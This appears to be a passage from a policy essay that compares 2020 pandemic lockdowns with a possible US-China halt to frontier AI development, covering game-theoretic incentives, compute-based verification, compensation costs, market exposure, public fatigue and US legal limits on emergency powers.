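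The same leaders behaved differently over masks and lockdowns because their incentives differed. If France kept a mask, Italy couldn't have it, but a French lockdown took nothing from Italy. Russia's vaccine is probably a closer parallel to an AI race than any lockdown, since the Russian government cut short safety testing, apparently to be first.

### Which game do Washington and Beijing think they are in?

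American officials mostly talk as though a lead in AI is valuable. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In September, Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At a meeting with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

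Xi's position sounds closer to an assurance game. He told Trump in September that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account of the talks in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. But keeping AI under human control doesn't necessarily mean halting it, and the Chinese government reacted coldly when American executives proposed slowing down.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made that proposal on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him. His plan included coordination with "authoritarian governments", though he acknowledged that getting China to cooperate would be difficult (Huamani, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). In the same essay, he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world and supported continued American limits on selling advanced chips to China (The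 News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026).

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied two days later that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He called for AI's "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Some Chinese experts were blunter. Gao Wen, a member of a national committee that advises on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". He wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology, as Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*.

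When an American proposes that both countries slow down while the United States keeps restricting China's access to chips, Chinese officials can understandably see it as a plan to keep China behind. Suppose that a halt froze the gap between the two countries and that staying behind lowered China's payoff by 3. China would then get 2 − 3 = −1 from a mutual halt, which is worse than the 0 it would get if both continued, and neither trust nor inspections would change that.

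Americans have the opposite worry, that a halt would let China catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt led by both countries and concede that the United States would lose its lead. Which worry is justified depends on the terms. A single limit on training lets the country that is behind catch up to the limit, while freezing each country at its present level preserves the gap. So even if the two governments agreed completely about the danger, they could still fail to agree on a halt.

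Trump and Xi have agreed on some smaller things, such as that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said this had "nothing to do with competition". He may well be right, because neither country gains if its own weapons start a war by mistake. The payoffs are then close to those of an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, though AsiaOne reports no arrangement for checking that either side complies.

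In September the two governments also set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, but Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what sort of incident would qualify. There was also some confusion over the technology's name. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese State Council's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI.

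These public statements are imperfect evidence of what leaders believe. A president who privately feared losing control of AI might still sound relaxed to avoid seeming desperate for a deal. But the leaders' actions are consistent with what they say. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. On balance, American leaders seem to think a lead is worth having, and Chinese leaders seem at least unwilling to accept staying behind.

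Evidence of danger would have to convince both governments before either stopped, and each would have to know that the other was convinced. If Beijing decided that a lead was worthless but Washington still valued it at 4, Washington would continue, and Beijing would too because it expected Washington to. In 2020, a government that feared the virus could close its own restaurants without having to convince another government.

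### What would verification require?

If states could verify that others were keeping to an agreement, each would be more confident that the others had halted, which is what they need to cooperate in an assurance game. Verification could also help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that expected inspectors to notice a violation within weeks would expect to gain only a few weeks' lead by cheating.

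The draft agreement by Scher, Barnett and colleagues is among the most detailed proposals. The United States and China would lead it, be the first members of its executive council, and try to bring in every other country. The agreement would limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. These limits are strict enough that they would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or about four times the maximum.

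Governments would enforce the limits by prohibiting anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, or perhaps half that in practice, so 16 would perform about 8 × 10^15. At that rate, they would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24.

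A single hidden cluster of the permitted size therefore poses little threat. But a thousand of them working together could in principle reach 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half. Sending data between distant clusters would slow them down considerably, but researchers are getting better at this kind of distributed training. If it became efficient enough, Barnett writes, governments might have to lower the maximum size of unmonitored clusters and search more intrusively to find the smaller ones.

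Governments would locate chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. This would be easier because only a few factories make the most advanced chips and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant ways for the chips to report how they were being used.

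Barnett suggests that if the two sides didn't trust this monitoring, they could, as a last resort, switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. But this would also shut down the AI services that people already use.

One objection is that great powers will never let rivals inspect their military data centres. Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. That shows such inspections are possible, but they took much longer to arrange than lockdowns. The first START treaty was signed in 1991, nine years after talks began, while governments closed restaurants within days. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War treaties.

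AI is in some ways harder to inspect than missiles. Inspectors can count missiles and watch engineers destroy them. The largest openly available AI models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. An agreement would therefore work much better if it came before anyone trained a catastrophically dangerous model.

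States that expected an agreement might also prepare to evade it by secretly stockpiling chips. American export controls could make monitoring harder too. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips that Washington still allows them to buy, because China is trying to build its own chip industry. He thinks that industry is many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to monitor a second supply chain, but the draft agreement relies on chip production being concentrated.

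Better algorithms could also make the training limits obsolete. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP to train today would need 10^24 after about four years at the slowest rate, or about one year at the fastest.

Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research, and check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. So few people can advance frontier AI that a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. This safeguard will weaken as AI systems do more of the research.

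Penalties could make up for some of these gaps. If sanctions cost a state that continued alone more than 2, its payoff would fall from 4 to less than the 2 it could get by halting, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. Scher and colleagues mention sanctions, export controls and, if necessary, disrupting the offender's AI development. Sanctions could work against smaller countries. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a threat by either to attack the other's data centres would be hard to believe and dangerous to carry out.

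Scher and colleagues also accept that their proposed agreement could leak sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. The lack of political will is probably the larger problem. Both governments could begin the easier preparations now, such as counting their chips and telling each other where their large data centres are, without deciding whether to halt. They could naturally arrange this through the dialogue they started in 2026, but its announced topics are model testing methods and incident warnings.

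### Can a state act while its rivals hold back?

Without an agreement, a state could only halt alone. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years. A unilateral halt would therefore have at least a little value, contrary to what the games assume, because developers could use the time for safety research. But six months is short for a problem that Scher and colleagues think might take decades to solve.

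States have occasionally accepted large losses for a long time while their rivals held back. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, examine Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. Parliament banned British ships from the trade in 1807, when Britain was at war with Napoleon and its colonies used slave labour to produce more than half of the world's sugar. The campaign lasted 60 years. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that it cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income a year and that some 5,000 Britons died in it. As a share of the economy, that annual cost was more than twice the value added by the American AI industry in 2025.

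Much of the cost to Britain of ending its slave trade came from sugar business lost to Cuba and Brazil, where planters kept importing enslaved Africans. Traders carried more than two million people across the Atlantic after Britain had stopped. The British government paid Spain and Portugal to sign treaties against the trade, and its navy seized slave ships off West Africa. Compliance was hard to verify because the United States, which had banned the import of slaves, refused to let British officers search American ships until 1862. Slave traders of other nationalities therefore flew the American flag.

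Kaufmann and Pape explain the campaign mainly by domestic politics. Religious dissenters and evangelicals regarded British involvement in the trade as a national sin, and governments with weak majorities needed their support in Parliament at several points. The dissenters and evangelicals mainly wanted to reform their own society, so it mattered less to them that foreigners would take over some of the trade.

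British abolitionists got much of what they wanted as soon as British ships stopped carrying slaves, whatever other countries did, so their choice was similar to the one governments faced in the epidemic. Britain also had the strongest navy in the world and could put pressure on countries that continued the trade, and Cuban planters could not use their profits to threaten Britain's security. But a government that halted AI alone would get little protection from the catastrophe it feared, and its rival might become more powerful.

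The campaign shows that a state will sometimes accept a large loss to its rivals if enough voters care about what their own country does. Voters might similarly object to their country building AI that could kill people elsewhere, even if another country would probably build it. Such a movement could lead a government to halt alone, which the payoffs in these games would not predict. The remaining danger would depend on whether that government could persuade or pressure its rivals to stop too, and Britain needed 60 years to do that, even with the most powerful navy in the world.

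## Who paid for the closures, and who would lose from an AI halt?

Governments that closed businesses in 2020 also replaced much of the income that owners and workers lost. On 20 March, the British government told pubs and restaurants to shut and promised to pay most of the wages of staff left without work. Taxpayers bore the cost, mainly through public borrowing. The closures probably met far less resistance than they would have if millions of people had faced ruin. A government that halted AI could try to compensate people in the same way. But the 2020 schemes mainly replaced wages and sales, whereas an AI halt would mainly reduce the value of shares, and those losses would be much harder to compensate.

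### How the 2020 schemes worked

Britain's furlough scheme paid employers 80 percent of the usual wages of each employee they kept on without work, up to £2,500 a month. According to HM Treasury and HMRC's *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation* (2023), it supported 11.7 million jobs at 1.3 million employers and had cost £70 billion when it closed in September 2021. The two departments estimate that it kept about 4 million people from losing their jobs, and that the resulting tax revenue reduced the net cost to £25 billion. They were evaluating their own scheme, although outside reviewers checked a draft.

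In late March 2020, the US Congress passed the CARES Act, a package worth about $2 trillion. It included the Paycheck Protection Program, which eventually lent around $800 billion, mostly to businesses with fewer than 500 employees. A business could borrow up to ten weeks of payroll costs, to a maximum of $10 million. The government cancelled the debt if the business spent at least 60 percent of the loan on payroll and the rest on bills such as rent, and kept its staff numbers and wages close to their earlier levels. If a lockdown order kept a business from returning to full activity, its debt could still be cancelled without it rehiring everyone.

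Autor, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program*, calculate that 94 percent of eligible businesses, weighted by employment, took a loan. The government had no system for finding out which small businesses needed help, so it let banks lend to almost any that applied. This got about half a trillion dollars out within months, but much of it went to businesses that would have survived and kept their staff anyway. Between 66 and 77 percent of the money lent in 2020 ended up with owners and shareholders, and each year of employment that the program saved cost $169,000 to $258,000.

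Congress treated airlines differently. It provided $63 billion to cover their payrolls and those of their contractors, initially for six months and then through two extensions, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Treasury’s Assistance to the Airline Industry and National Security Businesses* (2026). In return, airlines had to maintain employment, limit executives' pay, and stop paying dividends and buying back shares. The largest recipients also gave the Treasury $15 billion in notes, a form of debt, and those with publicly traded shares added warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The warrants gave taxpayers a share of the gain if the airlines recovered, and the Treasury sold them for $483 million in 2024.

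The conditions did not always prevent layoffs. FreightWaves' *House committee slams airline contractors for layoffs after COVID aid* describes ground-handling companies that took the aid and still dismissed staff, until a congressional committee chairman demanded that they stop.

By January 2021, governments around the world had provided nearly $14 trillion in support, according to IMF figures reported by Rappler (2021). Of this, $7.8 trillion was extra spending and forgone taxes, and the rest was loans, guarantees and share purchases. By October 2021, governments had announced a total of $16.9 trillion, according to a chapter for the IMF by Lizarazo, Piazza and colleagues (2021).

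Rich countries could afford to spend far more than poor ones. Between 2019 and 2020, the average government deficit grew from 3.0 to 10.8 percent of GDP in advanced economies but only from 3.9 to 5.2 percent in low-income countries. India's deficit grew by 5.4 percentage points, about half as much as Britain's, although its lockdown was harsher and its people had fewer savings. So governments could impose closures without paying as generously as Britain did, at least for a few months. Some of the money also covered losses that government orders had not caused. Airlines, for example, needed support because air travel had fallen by more than 90 percent, and many of the missing passengers had chosen not to fly.

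### Could governments borrow as cheaply now?

The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds, roughly what the American government pays to borrow for ten years, stayed below 1 percent from April to December 2020. The BBC's *Long live furlough* pointed out that Britain also borrowed at record-low rates while paying for furlough. Borrowing costs stayed low because investors wanted safe assets and central banks bought huge amounts of government bonds with newly created money. Central banks could do this without much immediate concern about inflation because people were spending so little.

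In late 2026, inflation is high and central banks are raising interest rates. The ten-year Treasury yield passed 5.30 percent, a level rarely seen since 2002, overnight before 1 October, then dipped and was back above 5 percent on 1 December (Once, 2026, *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%*). Britain was paying about 5.2 percent to borrow in late November. Investors fully expected the US Federal Reserve to raise its rate by a quarter of a point on 9 December (Morningstar, 2026, *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise*), and some of its policymakers had been considering half a point (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Hot US inflation report seals Federal Reserve rate increase*).

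Borrowing $800 billion costs the government $5.6 billion a year in interest at 0.7 percent and $40 billion at 5 percent. The United States also has more debt than it did before the pandemic. *Here's how much worse U.S. debt could get as Treasury yields surge* (Ma, 2026) describes a scenario in which publicly held debt would reach 222 percent of GDP by 2056, with interest rates a percentage point higher than forecast.

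However, an AI halt might make borrowing cheaper. AI companies are competing with governments for investors' money, and they would need less of it during a halt. Falling share prices can also send investors back to government bonds. Strategists at the bank SEB thought this was one reason Treasury yields fell in the second half of November. *Financial costs of an AI pause*, published under the name Bayesian Investor, forecasts interest rates in 2029 of about 7 percent with a pause and 11 percent without one. Even 7 percent would be high by the standards of 2020, and central banks could not buy bonds as freely as they did then while trying to reduce inflation.

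### How much American wealth depends on AI?

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that about 40 percent of the stock market was tied to AI and that a record one-third of American wealth "rides on those same equities". If that were right, halting AI would threaten a third of Americans' wealth.

The one-third figure almost certainly comes from Federal Reserve data that Axios had reported in early June. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) gives 33 percent as the share of household wealth in *all* stocks at the end of 2025, including banks, supermarkets and oil companies. If 40 percent of the stock market is tied to AI, and households own a typical mixture of shares, a better estimate of the share of their wealth in AI-linked companies is 40 percent of 33 percent, or about 13 percent.

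The 40 percent is harder to trace because Axios gives no source for it. In January, Axios' *What the stock market needs from the AI trade in 2026* (2026) put the AI-linked share of the S&P 500 at nearly 50 percent. Goldman Sachs put it at about 45 percent in April, according to investingLive's *AI stocks near 45% of S&P 500 weight, Goldman flags rising concentration* (2026). JPMorgan attributed 44 percent to 30 companies, according to Benzinga's *The S&P 500 Is More Concentrated Than The Nifty Fifty* (2025). The nearest match is about 38 percent, but that was the share of the index's value made up by its ten largest companies in July, whatever their business, according to Chase's *Economic outlook*.

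All these estimates include the full value of companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet, which were very profitable before the AI boom. A halt would not restrict their older businesses or the AI services they already sell.

Most of the losses from an AI halt would fall on rich people. The wealthiest tenth of households own about 87 percent of household stock wealth. *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026) reports that the top 1 percent hold 51 percent of stocks and mutual fund shares, and the bottom half less than 1 percent. But many people of ordinary means have retirement savings in the stock market. Those close to retirement would suffer most, because they might have to sell before prices recovered.

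Falling share prices would also reduce spending. Peck and Phillips cite Federal Reserve research that people spend about one cent more for each dollar they gain in the stock market. American households owned $74 trillion of shares in mid-2026. If those shares fell 27.8 percent, as Bayesian Investor predicts for the S&P 500, households would be about $20.6 trillion poorer and would spend roughly $200 billion less, or 0.7 percent of GDP. That drop would hurt, but it would be far smaller than the fall in output in 2020. The economist Krishna Guha, whom Peck and Phillips interviewed, thinks the economy is more vulnerable than usual to a market fall because half of recent growth in consumer spending has come from gains in wealth.

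### Lenders, builders and disappointed customers

Companies building data centres have borrowed heavily. *AI Trade Risk* (Suresh, 2026) cites an estimate by the Kobeissi Letter, a financial newsletter, that 15.4 percent of investment-grade debt is tied to AI. Cautious investors such as pension funds and insurers buy investment-grade debt because rating agencies think it will very likely be repaid. If AI were halted, these investors would lose little on loans to a company like Microsoft, which could repay them from its other businesses. A company that had borrowed to build one data centre for one AI developer would find it much harder to repay its loans if the developer no longer needed the data centre.

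Chip makers would lose orders immediately. Construction workers would lose jobs on data centres, but such work was a tiny part of the economy in 2025. Electricians could wire houses and factories instead, though they might have to move, because developers often build data centres far from large cities.

Companies that had planned to use better models would be the hardest to compensate. In 2020, governments calculated payments from wages or payrolls, which employers had already reported for tax. A company that expected a future model to halve its costs would have no such record, and nobody could check its claim because the model would not exist.

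### Testing the Bayesian Investor estimate

Bayesian Investor assumes that in late 2027 governments begin to see AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. During the two-year pause that follows, an international agency restricts data centres above a certain power. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, and AI progress slows by a factor of five. Some of the spare chips are used to run finished models. After the pause, regulation allows AI to progress at half its unrestricted rate.

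The table shows the predicted falls in share prices.

| Companies | Immediately | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | 69% | 64% |
| Chip makers | 56% | 50% |
| Companies selling AI applications | 44% | 34% |
| Large cloud companies | 34% | 24% |
| S&P 500 companies outside AI | 12% | 1% |
| Total | 27.8% | 17.6% |

The immediate loss is $20 trillion out of $72 trillion. Bayesian Investor expects markets to overreact at first, partly because investors who bought shares with borrowed money have to sell. This overreaction explains why companies unrelated to AI fall by 12 percent and then recover. The sector losses add up to the stated total, but that total includes $3 trillion for frontier developers, some of which may not be in the S&P 500 by 2028. Removing all of those developers reduces the fall to 26 percent.

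The revenue forecast looks extravagant, but it would be possible with the economic growth it assumes. Without a pause, AI revenue grows from $350 billion in 2025 to $200 trillion in 2040, more than the whole world now produces in a year. Bayesian Investor also assumes that annual economic growth rises gradually to 30 percent by 2040. If it rose in a straight line from 3 percent in 2025, the economy would be about eleven times its present size by then. The forecast therefore depends on whether investors in 2028 will believe in such growth. Few do now, or interest rates would already be much higher.

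Bayesian Investor gives a $20 trillion fall in the market and an "implied" loss of $839 trillion in the value of the AI sector. The second figure is plainly wrong, because all the AI companies in the model are worth only $37 trillion before the pause. It is almost exactly 7.5 times the $112 trillion present value of the revenue AI companies would forgo. The model apparently multiplies a sum of many years' revenue by a ratio meant for a single year's revenue, and so counts future revenue twice. This error does not affect the 27.8 percent, which comes from adding up the losses by sector.

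Most of the lost revenue comes long after the pause. AI companies forgo about $543 trillion in undiscounted revenue between 2028 and 2040. Only $1.8 trillion (0.3 percent) of that falls in the two years of the pause, while 70 percent falls in the last three years of the forecast. The loss is so large because Bayesian Investor assumes permanent regulation that keeps growth slower for the following decade. The length of the pause hardly matters by comparison, since extending it from one year to four increases the immediate fall in the S&P 500 only from 27.5 percent to 29.6 percent.

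The estimate is most useful as a rough indication of scale. A fall of 27.8 percent would be smaller than the one in early 2020, when the S&P 500 lost 34 percent in under five weeks and governments still imposed lockdowns. But the index had regained its old peak by August 2020, and investors mostly blamed the virus for their losses, whereas after an AI halt they would know which governments were responsible.

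### Weeks, years or decades

In 2020, governments announced closures for a few weeks at a time. Britain's first lockdown was due for review after three weeks, but pubs in England stayed closed for fifteen weeks, until July. Later waves brought further closures, and some support schemes lasted well over a year. Proposed AI halts range from the six-month pause on training that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023 to Barnett and Scher's moratorium, which might last decades.

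A short closure with a known end is relatively cheap to compensate. A government only has to replace the income lost during the closure, because customers come back afterwards. Private lenders will also help. Airlines raised more than $50 billion from private markets during the pandemic because lenders expected people to fly again.

Shareholders' losses from a halt depend on how long it lasts and how profits recover afterwards. Suppose a company's profits grow by a fraction *g* each year, and investors discount future profits by *r* a year because they prefer money sooner and dislike risk. If the company earns nothing for *T* years and then returns to the profits it would have had anyway, its shares keep a fraction ((1+*g*)/(1+*r*))^*T* of their value. If all its future profits are instead delayed by *T* years, the shares keep only (1/(1+*r*))^*T*. With *g* at 5 percent and *r* at 8 percent,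 the losses are as follows.

| Length of halt | Profits return to their old path | All future profits delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1% | 4% |
| 2 years | 5% | 14% |
| 10 years | 25% | 54% |
| 30 years | 57% | 90% |

Restaurants were closer to the middle column, because a restaurant that reopened could soon serve as many meals as if it had never closed. AI developers would be closer to the right-hand column, because researchers would resume roughly where they had stopped. The table exaggerates the loss to AI companies in one way, because they would still earn money from existing models. It also omits lasting regulation. If a halt permanently reduced a company's profit growth from 5 to 2 percent a year, its shares would lose half their value even if profits never stopped.

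Investors would have to guess when an open-ended halt would end. If they expected it to last decades, share prices would fall almost as far as if it were permanent, and lenders would stop financing half-built data centres. Governments could announce an end date to prevent this, but investors would believe it only if they thought the danger would be over by then. If governments extended the halt once, investors would doubt the next date.

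The government could afford to replace the AI industry's lost income for a while. American AI had value added of about $250 billion in 2025, so replacing all of it for two years would cost $500 billion, less than the Paycheck Protection Program. If the industry kept growing by a factor of 2.4 each year until 2027, two years would cost about $2.9 trillion, more than the whole CARES Act. The bill would be smaller if companies could keep selling existing services. Compensating shareholders for a $20 trillion fall in the value of their shares would cost 25 times as much as the Paycheck Protection Program. No government could afford that, and governments did not promise to restore share prices in 2020.

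A promise of compensation could also make a halt more expensive. The Congressional Budget Office warns that rescuing airlines may lead companies and investors to take bigger risks because they expect another rescue. If AI investors expected the government to cover their losses from a halt, they would have less reason to avoid funding data centres that only frontier training could pay for.

### Are a few large companies harder to stop?

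The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. AI companies are an extreme case. Bayesian Investor estimates that five cloud companies would lose $7.5 trillion from a halt, an average of $1.5 trillion each. A company facing that loss could rationally spend $1 billion on lobbying if this made a halt even a tenth of a percentage point less likely. No restaurant owner had a comparable reason to fight the lockdowns, and thousands of small restaurants had to organise to be heard. The large meatpackers, by contrast, helped write the order that kept their plants open.

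The opposite view is that governments can deal more easily with a few large companies than with millions of small ones. The 2020 aid schemes support this, at least on administration. The US government paid small businesses almost indiscriminately because it could not examine each one, but it could set conditions for airlines on pay, jobs and dividends, and take a financial stake in their recovery. A government halting AI would have to supervise perhaps a dozen developers and the owners of the largest data centres. It could offer to guarantee their debts in return for compliance.

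Airlines accepted conditions on government aid because they badly needed money, and they avoided strict terms when they had a choice. Congress authorised up to $46 billion in loans for airlines and companies important to national security, but the Treasury lent less than $3 billion, partly because of the loans' conditions and partly because payroll support was available. AI companies have customers and eager investors, so they would have little reason to accept payment for stopping voluntarily. A government would have to order the halt before its offer of support became attractive. The small number of companies would therefore make a halt easier to carry out, though also more difficult to decide on.

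Developers might also resist less if a halt applied to all of them. Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development, and that signatories thought no company could risk slowing down alone. A halt that binds every developer would at least protect each from being overtaken. Chip makers and data-centre builders would get no such benefit, because they would lose orders from every developer.

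## Did the lockdowns make another emergency halt easier or harder?

For about a year, the first lockdown probably made further lockdowns easier. England locked down in March 2020, November 2020 and January 2021, and after the first time officials had rules to copy and a furlough scheme to extend. The longer-term effect seems to have been the opposite, at least in the United States, where legislatures and courts took away some of the powers officials had used. This matters for AI because some supporters of a halt expect that one halt would make later ones easier.

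### Support at the start

A political survey was already under way in 15 Western European countries in March 2020, when seven of them locked down. *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) compared people who answered just before their country's lockdown with people who answered just after. The two groups were similar in age, education and political outlook, so a difference in their support for the government probably came from the lockdown.

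After a lockdown began, the share of people intending to vote for the prime minister's or president's party was about 4 percentage points higher, and the share for all governing parties together was 6 points higher. Trust in government and satisfaction with democracy each rose by about 3 percent of the survey's scale. People's left-right positions did not change.

Bol and colleagues think citizens understood that lockdowns were necessary and rewarded the governments that imposed them. They found little evidence that people were simply rallying behind their leaders in a crisis, because support did not grow as deaths rose. But the survey ended on 3 April, before most of the lockdowns could have visibly reduced hospital admissions, so voters were rewarding the decision to lock down rather than its results.

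Bol and colleagues ran the same test on orders that closed only schools or workplaces and found no effect on support. This fits Foad and colleagues' suggestion that people judge a danger by how drastic the response is. An order to stop training AI models is more like a workplace closure than an order to stay at home, so a government that halted AI could not count on becoming more popular.

### Did people get tired of restrictions?

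Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic*, followed opinion in seven European countries and the United States from September 2020 to July 2021. They surveyed about 500 people per country in each of 12 or 13 rounds, for a total of 49,116 responses. They measured fatigue by asking whether people agreed that they could not keep up with the restrictions for much longer.

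On a scale from 0 to 100, average fatigue rose by 5.8 points every six months. It also rose when governments tightened restrictions, and fell by about 2 points when daily deaths rose by 10 per million residents. People apparently found the same rules easier to bear when they could see the need for them.

The table shows how much fatigue mattered for five political attitudes, which were also measured on scales from 0 to 100. The middle column compares the most fatigued people with the least fatigued. The right-hand column uses people who answered more than once to estimate how much a person's attitudes would change in going from no fatigue to the maximum.

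| Attitude | Difference between people | Change within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to the restrictions | 39.5 | 11.6 |
| Worry about democratic rights | 36.2 | 9.3 |
| Belief that the government was hiding information about the virus | 29.1 | 3.1 |
| Support for protests against the restrictions | 27.6 | 8.7 |
| Distrust of the government | 14.2 | 3.8 |

The right-hand column is better evidence that fatigue caused discontent, because people who already distrusted the government may also have tired of its rules sooner. But about half of the people who answered more than once were Danish, so the figures are weaker evidence about the other countries.

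These effects are too small to explain a general revolt. If average fatigue rose by 5.8 points in six months, and a rise in fatigue from 0 to 100 increased opposition by 11.6 points, then those six months raised average opposition by only about 0.7 points. Jørgensen and colleagues suspect that fatigue was strong in a small part of the public, and lonely people reported much more fatigue. A minority that has suffered badly can still organise protests and press legislators to change the law.

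Other studies suggest that duration is a problem. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which people were less willing to accept a lockdown the longer it lasted, and cared much less about how extensive it was. American support for distancing fell between April and June 2020 but held steady until November. Even China's government, which does not face competitive elections, abandoned its strict controls in December 2022, soon after widespread protests.

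This looks discouraging for an AI halt that might last years. However, The Living Library's *A worldwide assessment of COVID-19 pandemic-policy fatigue* summarises a study of behaviour from March to December 2020, which found that people tired of keeping their distance from others but not of wearing masks. They seem to tire of measures that are a heavy daily burden. A halt to training would require almost nothing of most people, who could go on using existing AI. The effect of deaths on fatigue is more worrying, because during a halt there would be no daily death toll to remind people why it was imposed.

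### How American law changed

In the United States, state governments hold most public health powers, and legislators in every state proposed bills to curb them. *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders* (Moran-McCabe and Baumle, 2022) found that laws limiting the emergency powers of governors or state health officials took effect in 21 states between January 2021 and May 2022. In 14 of these states, the laws limited governors, state health officials and local health officials. Republicans led most of this effort, but the 21 states included New York and New Jersey, which had Democratic governors.

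By September 2021, a broader count by Kaiser Health News had already reached 26 states, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *More than half of states have rolled back public health powers* (2021). Some of the laws limit how long an order can last. In Florida, a local emergency order now expires after seven days unless the local governing body votes to extend it, for up to 42 days in total, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Public Health Authority*. Other laws give legislators a veto. Ohio's legislators can cancel the health department's orders on their own. Kansas lets counties adopt weaker rules than the governor's.

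Legislators were still passing such laws in 2025, when Utah barred its health departments from prohibiting gatherings during a declared emergency, according to ASTHO, the association of state health officials. Michigan Public's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* (2026) reports that some officials have become reluctant to use the powers they still have, after people harassed and threatened them during the pandemic. The public health lawyer James Hodge defends some of the changes because they make officials more accountable for very restrictive measures. A governor who has to persuade the legislature may also keep public support longer. Moran-McCabe and Baumle found no studies of how the new laws affect health.

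The Supreme Court limited emergency powers in three important cases. In November 2020 it blocked New York's limits on religious services. In the areas with the worst outbreaks, the state had allowed only 10 people at a service, while businesses it considered essential could admit any number. Four months earlier, the Court had refused to lift Nevada's limit on worship. *Reclaiming Public Health Authority* attributes the change to Justice Amy Coney Barrett replacing Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

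In August 2021 the Court ended a nationwide ban on evictions that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had ordered to slow the spread of the virus. The CDC relied on a 1944 law that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. The Court held that Congress must speak clearly to give an agency powers of great economic and political significance, a rule lawyers call the major questions doctrine.

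In January 2022 the US Supreme Court blocked a rule from the federal workplace safety agency that would have required about 84 million employees to get vaccinated or to wear masks and take weekly tests. It held that Congress had let the agency regulate dangers at work but not public health in general. On the same day, it allowed a vaccine requirement for staff at health facilities that receive federal money, because the law on those facilities gave the government clearer authority.

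None of these three cases concerned an order to close a business. Most state courts continued to interpret health powers broadly, although the supreme courts of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin ruled that officials had exceeded their authority. The American backlash therefore made lockdowns harder to order and extend, but it did not establish that closing industries in an emergency is illegal.

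### Which limits would apply to an AI halt?

The new state laws would hardly affect a halt to frontier AI, because they restrict governors and health officials, and such a halt would almost certainly come from the federal government.

The ruling on worship would not help AI companies either, because it protects religious groups from being treated worse than comparable businesses. But the First Amendment also protects speech. In the 1990s the federal government used export rules to stop people from publishing encryption software, and several courts decided that the software's source code counted as speech. A ban on publishing AI research or code would face similar challenges. A limit on the computation a company may use to train a model would be easier to defend.

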